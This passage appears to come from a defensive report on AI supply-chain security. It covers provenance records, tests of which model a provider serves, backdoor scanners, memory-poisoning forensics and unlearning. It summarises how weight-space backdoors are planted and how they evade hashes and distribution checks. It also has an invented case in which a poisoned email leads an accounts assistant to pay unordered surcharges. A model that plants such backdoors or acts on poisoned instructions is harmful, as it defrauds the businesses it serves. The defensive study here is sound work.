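Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a training platform that acts as a neutral observer. Its users upload data, a base model and settings, but they cannot run their own code on the platform, so they have no way to alter the record it keeps. The prototype trains only classification and regression models on tables and images. A record for a fine-tuned language model could follow the same steps. Suppose the contractor used such a platform for the next version of the accounts assistant:

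1. The contractor uploads 4,000 selected sessions, and the platform computes a hash of the file.
2. The platform hashes the base model and notes the training settings and the exact software environment.
3. It trains the model in that environment.
4. It hashes the finished weights and signs a file that links those inputs to that output. The file uses in-toto, a format for signed supply-chain records.
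5. It generates an AI bill of materials from the same information and signs that too.
6. The wholesaler checks both signatures with the platform's public key, hashes the model it received and finds that the hash matches.
7. The hosting company compresses the weights to 4 bits and puts them into service.

If the 4,000 sessions include the one in which the assistant ignored the supplier register, the hash in step 1 is the correct hash of a poisoned file. Every later hash and signature is also correct, so the model passes step 6. The wholesaler's check would detect a swap of the dataset after step 1 or of the weights after step 4, but it cannot detect poison added earlier.

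An attacker could also tamper with the base model. Its hash identifies the file, but the contractor has no record of how the model was pretrained. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2 (roughly 5,600 of 2.78 billion) so that a trigger made the model produce a short marker he had chosen. This took less than six minutes. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position he checked. The sample is small and the marker was harmless, but a publisher who hashed this file would give customers a valid checksum for a backdoored model.

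The record also doesn't cover step 7, because the compressed file has a different hash. This gap is easier to close. Cesarano and Monperrus classify compression as deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output. The contractor can therefore repeat the compression with the same software and settings and compare the resulting file's hash with that of the hosting company's file.

Records like these are useful only if someone acts on them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a software gate that allows, quarantines or blocks each model, dataset or package before it enters a trusted environment. The gate looks for signed statements about the training data, code, settings and random seeds, as well as the file's format, embedded code and required permissions. If a signature is missing, the gate quarantines the file until a person reviews it.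 Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate and concede that integrity checks cannot rule out backdoors.

### What a bill of materials can tell a buyer

An AI bill of materials is most useful when someone announces that a part is compromised. After the LiteLLM attacks, a company with a current list could have searched it for LiteLLM in seconds instead of writing to every supplier.

In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) propose a format for AI bills of materials that includes a hash of the model, the sources of its training data, its numerical precision, the type of processor it runs on, and a hash of the software container. They report 98.7% fidelity when repeating the recorded work in another environment. That test used a cancer-prediction model built from decision trees, which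 is far easier to reproduce than a language model.

The list is only as reliable as the tool or person that wrote it. Radanliev and colleagues cite studies in which tools that generate ordinary software bills of materials listed different parts for the same input. A wholesaler that compares two deliveries should therefore check that the same version of the same tool produced both lists. Otherwise it may investigate a change that never happened. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that developers write the model descriptions on sites such as Hugging Face by hand, and that nothing confirms the descriptions are complete or true.

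### Four gaps in the supply chain

Cesarano and Monperrus name four properties that ordinary software can have and AI systems currently lack. *Verifiability* means that an outside party can establish that a model is what its producer says it is. As noted earlier, repeating the training cannot establish this, because the order of arithmetic varies between runs. The order matters because computers round numbers as they add them. With three significant digits:

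(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

A mismatch is therefore certain whether or not anyone tampered with the training, so it gives the outside party no information.

As one remedy, the two researchers suggest repeating the training several times and checking whether the delivered model falls within the normal spread. Tanveer's measurements suggest that a careful attacker could pass this check. He compared two copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned the same way but with different random seeds. By a standard measure of how much two models' predictions differ, they were about 3,770 times further apart than the backdoored Phi-2 was from its original. Tanveer warns that the comparison is rough because GPT-2 and Phi-2 are different models, but a factor in the thousands leaves a lot of room for error.

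*Versioning* means that an operator can fix the version of every part of a system and return to an earlier combination that worked. An adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on, but nothing enforces the match, as with the retrieval index described earlier. Cesarano and Monperrus want a lock file for the whole system, but a customer cannot lock the version of a model that only its provider holds.

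*Observability* means that operators can detect a change in behaviour and trace it to the part that changed. The paper imagines a team whose system starts giving worse answers during the same two weeks that somebody re-indexed the documents, tightened a filter and edited the system prompt. The team could tell these possible causes apart if every answer included the version numbers of the parts that produced it. The contractor could easily add a line with these version numbers to every payment record.

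*Traceability* means that someone can list everything that went into a model and everything made from it. A merged model has several parents, and a distilled one has both a teacher and a dataset. Current attestation formats describe steps with a single parent, so they cannot properly represent the origins of either kind of model.

The size of the supply chain makes all four gaps harder to close. The 48-project reference stack described earlier declares 4,664 direct dependencies, which lead to its 11,508 packages. The packages these projects depend on contain nearly four times as many lines of code as the projects themselves. The package count excludes indirect dependencies of projects written in C or C++, so the true total is higher. Few companies would run all 48 projects, but spending ten minutes on each package in the full stack would take more than 1,900 hours, about a year of one person's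 work.

### Evidence that only the provider can supply

Hardware attestation could show the wholesaler what software the hosting company is running. A processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that its manufacturer built in. The wholesaler compares that hash with the one for the approved software. If the approved software also checks the hash of the weights as it loads them, the wholesaler also learns which model is running.

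The performance penalty has become small. Zhou and colleagues report that the protected mode on Nvidia's Hopper processors slows most language-model queries by less than 7%. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected processors, so the guarantee holds only if the chip has no unpatched flaw. The larger obstacle for customers is that only the provider or host can turn on the protected mode.

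Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of hosted models, which included 50 defences. Ten of the defences use cryptography or special hardware to protect customers against the provider, but customers cannot adopt any of the ten without the provider's cooperation.

Of the ten, only the protected processors and zkLLM address the question of which model is answering. zkLLM produces a mathematical proof that the provider ran the model correctly. Each proof takes up to 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model, which might suit an occasional spot check but not every invoice. The other eight are slow cryptographic protocols for hiding the customer's data from the provider. One takes about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 100-token reply would take more than eight hours.

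Of the 50 defences of all types, 20 protect against the provider, and customers can deploy six of those on their own. Five of the six disguise or withhold sensitive text in the customer's requests, and the sixth is a statistical test of the model being served. Zhou and colleagues also compared seven groups of standards and laws and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model processed a request, so a customer who wants this has to put it in a contract.

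### Testing which model is answering

The statistical test comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The customer sends the same prompts to the hosted service and to a reference copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers. The test measures how alike two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. With S as the average count over many pairs of answers to the same prompt:

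distance = S(service, service) + S(reference, reference) − 2 × S(service, reference)

Suppose the service's answers agree with one another at 12 positions on average, the reference answers also agree with one another at 12, and a service answer and a reference answer agree at 10. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. To check whether 4 is unusually large, the customer shuffles all the answers, splits them into two random groups and computes the distance again, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances reach 4, the customer concludes that the service is not running the reference model. This rule gives a false alarm in 5% of tests on an honest service.

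In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of 10 answers each, for a total of 250 answers from each of the two models being compared. The test's median power, its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It was much weaker against a model stored at half precision, a very mild form of compression. It almost always detected a completely different model, but its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

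The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per test. The outputs of 11 services differed from those of the weights Meta had released. At a 5% error rate, chance would explain only one or two of these differences. A difference is not evidence of fraud, since a provider may have compressed the model or set a sampling option wrongly.

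Other researchers had less success with the method. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that its power against compressed versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. Serving software could also make the same model give noticeably different answers at a reputable provider. A customer can therefore learn little from median power about a particular model, so the contractor should first try the test on a compressed copy of that model that it has made itself.

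A dishonest provider could also save money less noticeably by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case by scoring how surprising each answer would be if the promised model had written it. The method adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, then counts the answers that remain very surprising. It sets the alarm threshold by running the promised model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations, so that an honest provider with unusual settings is less likely to fail the test.

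On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. The next table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect a substitute for the model Qwen3.8-27B under typical user settings.

| Substitute | 5% of requests replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, served by another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
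| Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are the same older model from two services, and the test almost never detected one of them. A pass is therefore good evidence against a substitute from another family, but weak evidence against the previous version of the same model. In the company's comparison, neither an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test nor the 100-prompt test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ever detected a 10% substitution. Each audit with *API-TAIL* cost less than $0.16 in service charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

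A customer who tests every month has to plan for false alarms. With a 5% rate, the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46, or 46%

The contractor could repeat each failed test with new prompts and act only if the second test also fails. This cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 3%. If a single test has a 77% chance of catching a change, requiring two failures lowers the chance of catching it in a given month to 60%, though the chance over two months is still 84%. The prompts should look like ordinary invoices and come from the usual account. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could recognise the test and answer it with the promised model.

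Both methods need a copy of the promised model's weights. If the provider keeps the weights secret, the contractor can only compare today's answers with ones it saved earlier, which can be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning from a single token of output, but only on services that reveal the probabilities behind each token. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text. It looks for prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely, because a slight change in the weights shifts how often the model picks each one. This method costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method and has been run on 131 services. Neither of these comparisons can show that the model was the promised one to begin with, or that a change was harmful.

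The risk is greatest with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three of them, and 45.83% of its identity tests failed. The contractor may buy access through a reseller to save money, so the wholesaler should check before signing.

### Searching finished models for backdoors

Confirming that the promised model is running does not help if that model has a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two results about the mathematical limits on finding backdoors, each with its own assumptions.

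The first method works for any model. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, and an input that carries a valid signature produces whatever output the attacker wants. If nobody can forge signatures, someone who can only send inputs to the model cannot efficiently find any input on which its output differs from that of a clean version. The proof does not rule out detection by someone who can read the weights.

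The second result, mentioned at the start, does cover such an inspector, but only for simple models built on random Fourier features, which combine many randomly chosen waves. The attacker trains the model on honest data with the correct procedure and tampers only with the random choices. If no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, as the proof assumes, then an inspector with the weights and all the training data still cannot detect the backdoor efficiently. A signed record of the model's dataset and training code would also be accurate, because the attacker changed neither.

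These proofs rule out a scanner that catches every possible backdoor, but a scanner can still catch the kinds that attackers are likely to plant. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one for models whose weights are available. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner prompts the model with the special markers from its chat format, which often makes it repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests short strings from these fragments. A string is a likely trigger if it draws most of the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt and makes the output much less random. Part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it.

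For backdoors that produce a fixed output, a table in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the scanner's results with those of three methods that examine weights.

| Method | What it needs | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Weights | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bulut | Weights and a trusted base model | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
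| Khilar, corrected version | Weights and clean models for comparison | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 |
| Tanveer | Weights; a trusted base model helps | 4 of 5 | All 17 rated "suspicious" |

The scanners were tested on few clean models, so their false-alarm rates are uncertain. A scanner with no false alarms on 13 clean models could still raise them on as many as 21% of clean models overall. The original version of Khilar's scanner flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Correcting for the overall size of each model's changes removed both false alarms, but another unfamiliar training method could cause new ones. Tanveer's scanner rated the fifth backdoored model "suspicious", the same verdict it gave every clean model, so a buyer could not use the scanner to clear a model.

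The results also depend on the type of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, with no fixed trigger phrase. Of 512 passages sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor. The paper did not test the complete scanner, but the scanner has little to analyze if the model does not repeat its poisoned examples. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a detector that looks for changes in a model's refusals failed on backdoors that make a model misclassify text. The detector would probably also miss a planted bank account number, since paying an invoice involves no refusal.

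Finding a backdoor trigger is much harder for customers who don't have the model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts, hoping that it will eventually produce its own trigger. This method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds on average. At that rate, about 140 rounds would give a 95% chance of success, but results varied from 7.0% of rounds with one model to none of 200 rounds with one of the fine-tuned backdoors. The method also reported two false triggers in 1,185 rounds on clean models.

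The longest public effort to detect trojans in AI models was a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2019. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, found that analysing weights is fast but becomes much less effective on large, complex models. Working backwards from a model's behaviour to the trigger needed more computing power but did better in the programme's competitions as models grew. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models, because there are too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea. They also found that models often learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data, so a flagged model may have a dangerous flaw that nobody planted.

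A scan still changes the odds that a model has a backdoor. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 models on a download site has a backdoor, and a buyer scans 10,000 of them with the same error rates as in Bulut's tests. The scan catches about 9 of the 10 backdoored models and flags about 219 clean ones. Only about 4% of the flagged models are backdoored, so the buyer should investigate a flag before accusing the publisher. A model that passes has about a one in 6,500 chance of having a backdoor, down from one in 1,000. These odds apply only if the backdoors resemble the ones Bulut tested.

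It may be easier to detect a backdoor when it activates than to find it beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a simple classifier used a model's internal activity to detect when it was about to misbehave. The classifier scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance, without knowing the trigger. The researchers had built those models for the experiment, so the classifier could perform worse on an attacker's model. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so the hosting company would have to run it.

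### When evidence expires

A valid test report can describe a model that has since changed. Koch proposes labeling every piece of evidence with the exact version it covers and the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new model, tool, policy or processor. If nobody knows whether one of these has changed, the evidence does not count. Koch also recommends rechecking the evidence immediately before taking an action that depends on it, because something may have changed since the approval. He has tested the rules only in his own reference software, but a company can apply them with a spreadsheet.

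The spreadsheet for the accounts assistant might look like this. The periods in months are judgements, because nobody has measured how quickly such evidence loses its value.

| Evidence | Who can obtain it | How fast it goes stale | What should trigger a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature of the model file | Anyone with the file and the signer's public key | Never for the same file, unless someone steals the signing key | A new file, including a compressed copy |
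| Signed training record | Contractor for fine-tuning; only the provider for pretraining | Stays accurate for that training run | Retraining, a new base model or news of a poisoned source |
| AI bill of materials | Contractor and payment tool's vendor | At the next update, often within weeks | A changed part or a newly announced vulnerability |
| Test of the contractor's screening | Wholesaler, with the contractor's help | At the next training run | A new filter or a new source of sessions |
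| Hardware attestation | Customers, if the hosting company offers it | At the next restart | New server software or a newly discovered flaw in the chip |
| Test of the served model | Contractor, with reference weights or saved answers | After one month | Worse results on the nightly test invoices, or a new hosting company |
| Backdoor scan | Anyone with the weights | After six months, as scanners improve | New weights or a better scanner |
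| Release test of the whole assistant | Wholesaler | After three months | A change to the model, tools, memory or retrieval, or a stronger attacking model |

The release test has to cover the whole assistant because parts that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. This test takes the most work, but it is the only item that covers the wholesaler's own mailbox, tools and memory.

To test whether the contractor screens the data as promised, the wholesaler adds 20 marked sessions to the nightly export, each showing a payment to an account that does not match the supplier register. It then asks the contractor which sessions its filter rejected. If the filter rejected all 20, the wholesaler can be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than about 14% of sessions like these. A filter that detects mismatched accounts may still miss other kinds of poisoned data, so the next test should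 use a different kind. Before it starts training, the contractor has to delete any marked sessions the filter missed.

The wholesaler also needs to decide in advance what to do if an item expires before its replacement arrives. It could let the assistant keep preparing payments but require a clerk to approve every one, including those below €5,000. At two minutes each, approving 400 invoices would take about 13 hours a month, which gives the wholesaler a good reason to press the contractor for the missing document.

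## Tracing an incident to its source and removing the cause

Even if every item on the wholesaler's evidence list is current, the assistant may still pay an invoice it should have stopped. The investigators then have to trace the payment back to a sentence that someone may have written months earlier. If they begin by deleting whatever looks suspicious, they may destroy evidence they need to find the rest.

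### From the payment back to the sentence

A safer order of work is:

1. IT disconnects the payment tool and stops the nightly export, but leaves every store as it is. It copies the memory, the retrieval index, the tool descriptions and the logs, and writes down which versions of the model and software were running.
2. It opens the full context of the bad session and lists each stored passage in it.
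3. It replays the session on a copy that cannot pay anyone, leaving out one passage at a time, to see which omission changes the result.
4. It follows that passage back to its write point, such as an email, an edited file or a tool update.
5. From the write point it works forwards to every note, summary, index entry, exported log and payment that drew on the same text.
6. It removes or corrects those items, then replays the session again.

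If no omission in step 3 changes the result, the cause is probably in the weights, or several passages support the same behaviour.

Between steps 3 and 6, the suspect items should be in quarantine, where investigators can read them but the assistant cannot retrieve them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists quarantine among the recovery steps an agent should support, along with replay from a safe checkpoint.

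### What the logs must already contain

Step 2 can fail if the software logged only the agent's memory searches. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) compared two sets of 108 sessions in which the agent's context contained a planted rule. Memory reads returned the planted text in all 108 sessions when the rule was also in the memory store, and in none when it was not. A log of searches could also miss notes that an assistant loads automatically at the start of a session, so the software should log the whole context.

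Actions also need records. Kasneci and Kasneci want each action's record to show the evidence the system used, how uncertain it was and which rule authorised the action. For deletions, *From Agent Traces to Trust* calls for a record of the reason, the evidence against the deleted item, the later actions that item affected and the recovery steps.

Labels on stored items have to show the right origin. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) gives each memory four fields: the agent that wrote it, the connection it came through, that agent's trust score at the time, and a history of changes. Investigators can then isolate everything one agent wrote. This would hardly help the wholesaler, because the same assistant writes nearly every note. Its labels have to identify the email or clerk each note came from.

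Records also have to last long enough to trace an incident. In the example of the retrained assistant, the contractor delivered the faulty version on day 180 and the bad payment came on day 290. The email that led to the payment was therefore at least 110 days old, but the wholesaler's mailbox keeps messages for only 90 days. IT would find nothing wrong in memory or in the mailbox, and the only surviving copy might be in the contractor's training files. A session log can influence the assistant for up to 360 days, so both companies should keep the sender, date and hash of each exported email for at least that long. The contractor should also agree in advance to search its files on request.

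### Finding the responsible document or memory

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, trace a wrong answer to planted documents without access to the model's weights. Their method, RAGOrigin, ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and feeds them to the model in batches of five, stopping once enough batches do not produce the wrong answer. It then scores each text it has covered on its closeness to the question, its relevance in meaning and how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. It splits the texts into two groups by score and treats the higher-scoring group as planted.

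On two collections with 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts, this method correctly classified 97% to 100% of the texts it examined across nine attacks. Each search took about two seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent. Removing the texts it identified reduced the attacks' success rate from between 69% and 100% to at most 1% in all five collections the researchers tested.

An earlier method uses a language model to identify which texts caused the error. Its accuracy fell to between 22% and 58% on four of the nine attacks, because the planted instructions also misled the investigating model. An investigator who pastes suspect emails into a chatbot and asks which one is malicious runs the same risk.

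RAGOrigin assumes that planted text caused the error. Its last step always flags a group of texts, even if the model made the mistake on its own, so the investigator should confirm that removing them changes the answer. Its tests used factual questions with five planted texts each, a pattern that is easier to spot than one odd sentence in a policy file. For long documents, *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a method that uses the logged retrieval to try to narrow the search to the exact characters responsible.

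Memories are harder to trace because they are short and often resemble one another. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replays a harmful event once for each retrieved memory, leaving that memory out, and scores the memory by how much less harmful the result is. It combines this score with a second one for memories that contradict their neighbours. Removing the top-ranked memories cut attack success on GPT-4o from 70% to 0% in question answering and from 83.3% to 0% in a task with several steps. With a DeepSeek model, 10% of the question-answering attacks still worked. Removing the same number of memories at random had almost no effect.

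The number of replays grows with the number of events and memories. Three bad payments with five notes each need 15 replays, which is manageable. But leaving out one memory at a time can miss a planted note that has a copy, because the copy still produces the bad result. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for coordinated memories, and their method failed once about 24% of the store was poisoned. Since systems such as A-MEM often retrieve an original and its copies together, the investigator should also try leaving out groups of similar notes.

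### Tracing behaviour to training data

Researchers compare gradients to estimate which training examples a model drew on, since no log records this. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the weights. If an example and a bad answer have similar gradients, training on the example probably made the answer more likely.

Full gradients are too large to store for a whole dataset. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, use only the last four blocks of the network and compress each layer's gradient to two short lists of numbers, *u* and *v*. They then compare a training example with a bad answer by adding up, over the layers:

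similarity = Σ (*u*₁ · *u*₂)(*v*₁ · *v*₂)

The method can process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. The researchers tested it on two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of the models' harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code samples. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure sample, the insecure sample scored higher 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model but only 60.4% with a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance.

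These scores are more useful for small datasets than for large ones. At 86.5%, an average of 13.5% of the clean examples rank above any given bad one:

0.135 × 939,343 ≈ 127,000 clean examples

0.135 × 4,000 = 540 clean examples

Nobody will read 127,000 examples to find the one responsible, but the contractor could read 540 sessions in a few days. At the Qwen model's rate, there would be about 1,600 sessions to read.

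A developer can also discard the highest-ranked examples without reading them. When Reddy and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% of a public training set and trained new models on the rest, an automated attack on the models' safety training succeeded up to 22% less often. Performance on ordinary tasks mostly held up. Discarding examples this way works as a general precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular planted example has been removed.

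Other results are less encouraging. In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues started from a single poisoned test example, which is roughly what an investigator has after an incident. Even an advanced version of the technique failed to link it reliably to the poisoned training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that real training collections have no known right answers, so researchers measure these methods on examples they planted themselves. For the contractor, a record of which emails each session contained will usually narrow the search faster than gradient-based methods. Those methods are worth trying when the record is missing, but only the party with the weights and the data can run them.

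### What deletion leaves behind

| Where the cause sits | Repair | What can remain | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval index | Delete the passages and the source file | Copies in mail, summaries in memory | Repeat the question after the next overnight indexing |
| Memory | Delete the note and everything derived from it | Reworded copies, exported sessions | Replay the bad session |
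| Tool | Restore the approved version or disconnect it | Payments, files and accounts it created | Review each action since the change |
| Weights | Retrain, train further, unlearn or withdraw | Downloaded copies, derived models, unidentified poison | Test the known trigger and variants of it |

A common mistake is to delete the passages from the index but leave the source file in the folder, so the overnight indexing job adds them again.

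*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measures a memory rollback by whether it repaired all the discovered descendants, such as summaries, skills and shared files, not just the first item reported. A descendant that nobody discovers stays in use. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) notes that deletion can leave content behind and that verifying deletion is still an open problem.

Few researchers have measured recovery. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often it succeeded or what resources it required. A month later, Chen, Xie and colleagues (*MemSecBench*, 2026) published recovery rates for 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. They planted malicious memories in 310 cases, then gave the agent a neutral request to repair its memory, without naming the planted text.

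On average, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases. They kept all the legitimate memories the test required in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. An administrator who checked only that the malicious content was gone would therefore count many damaging repairs as successes.

Repair success depended heavily on the agent program. With the A-MEM memory system and GPT-5.5, repairs succeeded in 93% of cases in OpenClaw and 24% in Hermes. Chen and colleagues ran each case once, and the language model that judged the results agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time, so small differences between systems mean little, but neither problem can explain a 69-point gap. If the wholesaler asks its assistant to clean its own memory, it should compare the result with a copy made beforehand.

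Source labels make automatic repair far more effective. *memorywire* (2026) reports a recovery score of 0.64 for deleting memories by their source label, compared with 0.036 for detectors that judge the text. The developers tested their own tool on their own benchmark, so the gap is more informative than the exact scores. Every automatic method failed when the instructions were embedded in memories from trusted sources. The tool can preview each deletion and, by default, lets users restore deleted items, which would limit the kind of damage that Chen and colleagues measured.

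### Getting poison out of the weights

If the poisoned data entered during fine-tuning, the contractor can discard the suspect sessions and fine-tune the clean base model again. For a few thousand sessions, this is the simplest repair and usually the best. Retraining costs far more for a provider whose pretraining data was poisoned, which is the main reason for interest in *unlearning*, methods that try to remove the effect of chosen training examples without retraining from scratch.

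Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. No method matched retraining without those examples across all the attacks.

The results depended on what the poison did. In an image classifier, one attack had lowered general accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But further training typically failed against poison aimed at particular inputs. Experiments on simpler models suggested that this is because poison moves the weights further than ordinary examples do, and in a direction that clean data barely affects. The two main models were small, the larger being a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters,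 so the exact results may not carry over to current models. *Position* (2026) argues that poison is still a good test of unlearning, because it shows whether the examples still influence the model, not just whether the model still repeats them.

Investigators rarely have the complete list of manipulated examples that Pawelczyk and colleagues supplied, and without it even retraining can fail. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining after removing 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the effect. The near-constant document counts that Souly and colleagues found make this plausible for language models too. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents and the provider finds 750, the remaining 250 could be enough to recreate the backdoor during retraining.

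Selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the parts of the network that matter most to the known poison, did better with partial knowledge. It removed one simple backdoor when investigators knew only 10% of the manipulated examples. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) cut the method's average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But dampening was also among the eight methods that fell short in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, so its success depends on the attack.

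Knowing the trigger helps more than knowing some of the poisoned examples. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trained poisoned models to state their own triggers, then used those triggers to train the planted behaviour away. Attack success fell to between 0% and 5.1% for five backdoors, with little loss of ability. Attack success stayed between 39% and 100% when the triggers were poorly recovered. Another defence in the comparison cut one model's score on a test of general knowledge from 39.7% to 11.9%.

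Two studies suggest a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training one backdoor out of a model also removed others, and proposes that a defender plant its own backdoor and then remove it. *BackFlush* (2026) independently reports the same effect. Both studies used backdoors that researchers had planted. A provider that tried this method would also have to confirm that it had removed its own backdoor. For a system that makes payments, restoring a clean earlier version is safer when one exists.

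### A poisoned email found after 40 days

The following case and its numbers are invented. It takes place before the wholesaler adopts its rules for context and memory, so the payment tool does not yet compare invoices with purchase orders. The assistant loads the five notes most relevant to each invoice.

On day 0, a dishonest registered supplier claims in an email that freight surcharges need no purchase order, and the assistant saves this as a note, which it applies to every supplier. On day 40, a clerk closing the accounts finds a €640 surcharge that nobody ordered. At 400 invoices a month, the assistant has run about 533 sessions since the email, and 520 of them ended in a payment. It has also written 140 notes and revised 25 older ones.

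In one version of the case, each note carries a label naming the email or the notes it came from, and each session record lists the notes it loaded. IT starts from the email and finds seven affected notes: the original, five later ones and one older note that the assistant revised. In the other version, without labels or lists, any note written or revised since day 0 might be affected, and any session might have used it.

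| To review | With origin labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 7 | 165 |
| Sessions | 61 | 533 |
| Payments | 58 | 520 |
| Staff time, at 3 minutes per note and 5 per payment | 5 hours | 52 hours |

Searching for the word "freight" would shorten the second list but miss some payments, because one of the later notes allows "small surcharges" without an order. IT could instead restore the memory from a backup made before day 0, which would remove all seven notes at once, along with 134 harmless new ones. The 520 payments would still take 43 hours to review.

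The contractor has to act as well, because the nightly export has been sending it these sessions. If the sessions are labelled, it deletes the 61 affected ones before the next training run. Otherwise it should leave out all 533, which also loses 40 days of good examples. If the contractor has already trained on them, the wholesaler needs to return to the previous version of the model while the contractor fine-tunes again.

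Labels would not catch advice from the assistant that a clerk typed into a policy document, because the clerk would appear as the author. IT therefore also has to search the policy folder for rules about surcharges and ask the clerks whether they copied any of the assistant's advice.

The review finds nine payments with surcharges that nobody ordered. To test the repair, IT replays each of the nine invoices on a copy of the system, twice with the seven notes and then twice without them. The first round shows that the replay can reproduce the fault. If the assistant then rejects the surcharge in all 18 runs of the second round, a true failure rate of up to 15% is still possible, so clerks should check every surcharge for another month. Purchasing can separately deduct the overcharges from any future invoices from the supplier.

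### Recalling a model and retiring it

A provider can withdraw a hosted model from every customer at once, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, but it cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Nguyen and colleagues describe a flagged text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared in 449 public code repositories and 82 applications on Hugging Face, and five of the repositories shipped container images that included the model. Deleting the model's page would stop new downloads from that page but would not remove the model from those images.

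The publisher of a compromised model can still warn people, but may not know whom to warn. Derived models are hard to find if their makers left out the label naming the base model or merged several models under a new name. A recall notice should give the model's hash as well as its name, so that people can identify renamed copies. The hash won't match copies that have been fine-tuned or compressed, because those changes alter it.

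It is harder to decide whether to publish a backdoor's trigger. Owners of derived models need the trigger to test their copies, but publishing it also gives everyone else a working attack on any copy still in use. The model's publisher could send the trigger privately to the owners it can identify, then publish it a few weeks later for the rest.

Retiring an AI system creates similar problems, even without an attack. Switching off an assistant does not cancel its mail password or its payment permissions. In one documented case, the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 began with an old key that nobody had revoked.

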